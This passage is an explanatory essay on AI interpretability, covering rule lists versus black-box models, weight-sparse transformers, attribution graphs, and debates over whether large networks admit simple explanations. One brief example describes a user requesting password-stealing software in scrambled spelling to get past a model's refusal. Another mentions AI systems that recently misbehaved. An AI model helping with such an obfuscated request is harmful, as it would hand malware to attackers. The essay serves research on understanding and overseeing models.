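An explanation can also match a model everywhere and still be far shorter than its list of parameters, like the 21 numbers that replace the bank's million-parameter linear network. Rudin would reply that the bank should then use the 21 numbers and discard the network. That is good advice, but it works because the 21 numbers successfully explain the network.

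Rudin's other objection, that two models can give the same answers for different reasons, is harder to answer. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in such data, and Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. If so, the linear model could predict the scores well and still be wrong about their causes. The mismatch in the formula therefore has to cover how a model reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves.

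Rudin also argues that nobody can trust an explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time, because a tenth of the explanations are wrong. This goes too far when people have access to both, because they can run the model and the explanation on the case in question and see whether the answers agree. They can't tell from this, though, whether the reasons agree.

### Whether accurate models have to be complicated

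If a simple model were just as accurate, nobody would have to explain a complicated one. Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
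- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, this list makes both kinds of error about as often as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS found the list by minimising the share of people misclassified plus λ times the number of rules. This is the cost formula again, but with mismatch measured against the facts instead of another model. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases. Finding the best list is hard in general, but CORELS took less than a minute.

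Short models are also less exposed to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks, because COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says that people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. The result suggests that the courts gain nothing from the secret formula, but it leaves open whether a neural network would do better than three rules. Two other pieces of evidence are more relevant. Rudin cites studies in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the accuracy of different methods on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The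 team gained more by reading the models' results to find and correct errors in the data.

All of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or the number of prior offences. People did much of the work of finding useful features when they chose the columns. A photograph is a grid of brightness values, so a model has to learn features such as "ear" or "wheel" from the pixels, and no list of three rules about single pixels will identify a cat. Rudin accepts that deep learning is much more accurate on images, but she argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

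Imitation seemed to offer another way to avoid giving up explainability for accuracy. In 2014, Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to reproduce the scores of deep ones instead of learning from the original labels. Scores carry more information than labels. For example, a deep network might give one photograph 90% for "cat" and 9% for "fox", so the shallow network also learns that this cat looks a little like a fox. Some shallow networks trained this way were about as accurate as deep ones, although they had done worse when trained on the labels alone. So a network may need its complexity only while it is learning a task.

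This result helps less with explanation than it might seem to. A shallow network can be very wide, and some imitators had about as many parameters as the deep networks they copied. Even a small imitator may reach the same answers in a different way, as ProPublica's linear model may have done. An engineer who replaces the deep network with its imitator avoids this problem, but then has to explain the imitator.

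### Training a language model to be readable

A language model needs more than three rules, but it could have far fewer connections. In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to nearly all of its layer's inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

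They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the model frozen at its average activations. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for the tasks.

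The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and nine connections. It works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

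Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It produces a signal at each opening bracket, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists, because extra tokens lower the average. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 tokens average only 0.05, the same as one in 20. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected error is much stronger evidence for an explanation than plausibility alone.

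These are favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly readable. In circuits for harder tasks, a concept was often still spread over several nodes that also did other jobs, though less than in dense models.

At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, so accuracy and readability don't always conflict. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that anyone will ever build a leading model this way. Making these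 models readable therefore mainly takes more computing power, and it takes too much for the models people most want to understand.

A less demanding use for sparse models might be to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model and a dense one together, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect, and Gao and colleagues describe both results as preliminary.

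*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea to single weights. It finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, unlike those in the dense models it tested. The remaining weights are zero and need no explanation. This supports the view that density is a large part of the difficulty, but it doesn't make sparse models any more efficient.

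### How much of a model circuit tracing covers

Anthropic's researchers tried to explain a commercial model as it was. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for a language model's MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a large dictionary of features, but it reproduces the layers' outputs from their inputs instead of reconstructing their activations. For a given prompt, the researchers can draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer.

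In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers tested this by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

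This is good evidence that the model worked out the state on the way to the answer. But the graph also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, so "it found the state, then the capital" is a true but incomplete explanation.

Attribution graphs also make it possible to measure how much completeness a shorter explanation gives up. Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of connections, so researchers remove the nodes with the least influence. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph, for a prompt about an acronym, to four different sizes. They scored how much of the input to the important nodes each version still accounted for, on a scale from 0 to 1:

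| Nodes left | Share accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes reduced completeness by about 0.0004 per node, and removing the last 28 reduced it by about 0.0043 per node, roughly ten times as much. A moderately short explanation can be nearly as complete as a long one, but shortening it further loses much more per node. Even 27 nodes are too many to hold in mind, so the researchers also group similar features by hand into "supernodes" such as "Texas". The resulting diagrams are even shorter and leave out more.

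Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, they didn't choose the prompts at random, and the model they studied is now two years old. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that a faithful description seems to need "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

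Some of what the method misses comes from the stand-in. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the best transcoder led to the same next token as the original MLP layers on only half of the test prompts, which came from a set that excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, that make the stand-in's output match the original model's exactly. Nobody can interpret these nodes, so they sometimes prevent an explanation. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace why because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

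The original method also does not explain where the attention layers direct attention. In one example, the model was given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it chose B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs, using pairs of features to explain where attention goes.

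Another limit is that each graph covers a single prompt. A joint review by researchers from five organisations describes the graphs as traces of one execution rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds any two numbers. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, but the graphs showed something like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs. Rudin's objection therefore applies to transcoders too, since a transcoder can give the right answers on every prompt and still misrepresent how the model works.

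Later work has reduced the labour. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features into supernodes, and its groups scored as high on automated tests of interpretability as groups made by people. On 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, it recovered the intermediate state in 97. They also annotated 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text and had another model select the ones worth examining by hand. *ADAG* (2026) presents a similar system that groups and describes neurons, tested mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. It works best if neurons are as readable as Tigges and colleagues report. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten components of a circuit, and one built on GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and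 three more in part.

Automation makes explanations easier to produce but not more faithful, and a recent result casts doubt on how researchers check faithfulness. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits with the models they came from, separately on the questions each model got right and wrong. Many circuits closely reproduced the model's right answers but failed to reproduce most of its errors.

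The usual tests can hide this. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a circuit matches all 90 correct answers but only two of the ten errors. The two agree on 92% of the questions, but this is weak evidence that they work the same way, because anything that can do the task will match the correct answers, whatever method it uses. Two pupils who know how to multiply will agree on 7 × 8, but if they also make the same unusual mistake, they probably share a method. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat reproducing a model's exact errors as necessary for a good explanation, though not sufficient. The OpenAI bracket circuit did well by a similar standard, since it showed where the model would go wrong.

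### Whether complex systems have simple explanations

Better tools might raise the share of prompts that researchers can explain from a quarter to nearly all, or they might reach a limit. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott predict a limit. They argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak nonlinear connections. They think researchers shouldn't expect to understand a network by following its neurons, just as meteorologists don't forecast rain by following molecules.

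They also point out that the parameters of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use fills about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a reduction of more than a billion to one were possible, they suggest, engineers could have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who argued similarly in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that problem long ago.

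This is a good argument against summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but a much weaker one against explaining a single answer. There may be no simple rule for finding pedestrians in general, but a network may have detected a pedestrian in a particular picture because of the legs below a parked van. That explanation fits in a sentence without implying that a sentence could replace the network.

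Hendrycks and Hiscott have a better point about exceptions. Much of a large model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases, which are the first thing a summary leaves out. The short account of the bank, for example, left out its most surprising rejections. Hendrycks and Hiscott also expect the greatest dangers in unusual cases, so even a summary that is right 98% of the time may be of little use for safety.

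They also point to a poor record. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found that the parts they had identified did less well when the task's format changed slightly. In 2025 the company gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they detected harmful intent in users' messages less well than a simple baseline did. But the essay appeared before the work on sparse transformers and the recent studies of neurons, so its claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" needs revising. The bracket circuit, at least, led to a correct prediction.

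Some pessimists go further and suspect that the behaviour of advanced AI systems is computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what a system will do is to run it. Even if they are right, someone who asks why a network rejected a loan already has the output and doesn't need to predict it. Irreducibility would matter more to someone who wants to know in advance what an AI agent will do over months of work, in situations nobody has tested.

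Nobody has shown that trained networks are irreducible in this sense. The hardness theorems don't settle the question because they concern the hardest possible networks. Gao and colleagues themselves worry that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view, that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. The Texas features support this view for one kind of question, but a few clear cases can't show that it holds in general.

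Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath reply to the pessimists by comparing the study of networks to biology. Biologists use molecular biology, genetics, ecology and other fields to answer different questions about an organism, and have no single complete account of it. Some of their most important theories came from watching organisms from the outside. Classical geneticists could predict how traits would pass to the next generation before anyone knew what genes were made of. Researchers may likewise need a circuit to answer one question about a network, a single direction in its activations to answer another, and only an experiment with its inputs to answer a third.

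This is closer to Hendrycks and Hiscott's view than the tone of their essay suggests. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. They reject explanations built up from the smallest parts but accept that people can understand networks at a higher level. The disagreement is mainly about which level will prove useful, and experiments can settle that one question at a time.

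Higher-level explanations work only if there is something stable to describe. A forecaster can explain rain by a cold front because air forms fronts, which behave in regular ways whatever the individual molecules do. It is still not known whether networks contain enough such patterns. Higher-level explanations also work best for questions about particular outputs. "Why did the model say Austin?" has a short answer, but "Is there any input on which this model would help with an attack?" is about every possible input, so its answer depends on the rare exceptions.

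*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to break models down completely into parts that people can interpret, described a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now puts more weight on describing models at several levels and on work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from what the models write.

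Neither change proves that full explanation is impossible. Lindsey mostly cites urgent needs, such as finding out why AI systems have recently misbehaved. But both teams evidently expect partial explanations to be useful sooner than full ones.

The Jacobian lens, one of Anthropic's newer tools, shows what such an explanation looks like. It estimates which words a model's internal state at a middle layer is likely to lead to later, and so identifies the concepts that state represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. For the Dallas prompt, a successful reading would be "Texas". It wouldn't show how the model got from Dallas to Texas, but that isn't necessary for many purposes.

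### Teaching people what a model knows

So far, what a person can already grasp has limited how long an explanation can be. If a network has found a pattern that people have no concept for, even a faithful explanation may make no sense to them. Mario Krenn, who researches AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, and probably soon. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. Krenn thinks this would defeat the purpose of physics, which is to understand things from first principles.

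People can learn new concepts, though, and a new concept shortens later explanations. A chess beginner has to be told that a knight's move is strong because it attacks the king and queen at once, and the opponent can save only one of them. For a player who has learned the word "fork", that word is enough. The length of an explanation therefore depends on the reader, and teaching can shorten it without making it less faithful.

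Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tested this idea with AlphaZero, the company's chess program. Kim drew on the "zone of proximal development", a term from education research for what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. Chess grandmasters tried to learn concepts from AlphaZero by solving puzzles built from board positions, without any explanation in words. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had consciously grasped some of the ideas behind the program's moves.

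It is hard to tell how much they understood. Someone can learn to find the right move without being able to say why it is right. The player has then learned the skill from the program, but still lacks the explanation. A chess player may be content with that, but scientists have to justify their methods to each other. Chess also has many puzzles with answers that a program can check, and most sciences have no obvious equivalent.

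Krenn hopes that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break an incomprehensible solution into pieces that people can manage. Mathematicians already read long proofs this way, one lemma at a time. This works because each lemma makes sense by itself. A network's solution would have to divide into pieces that do too, and training does not particularly favor such solutions.
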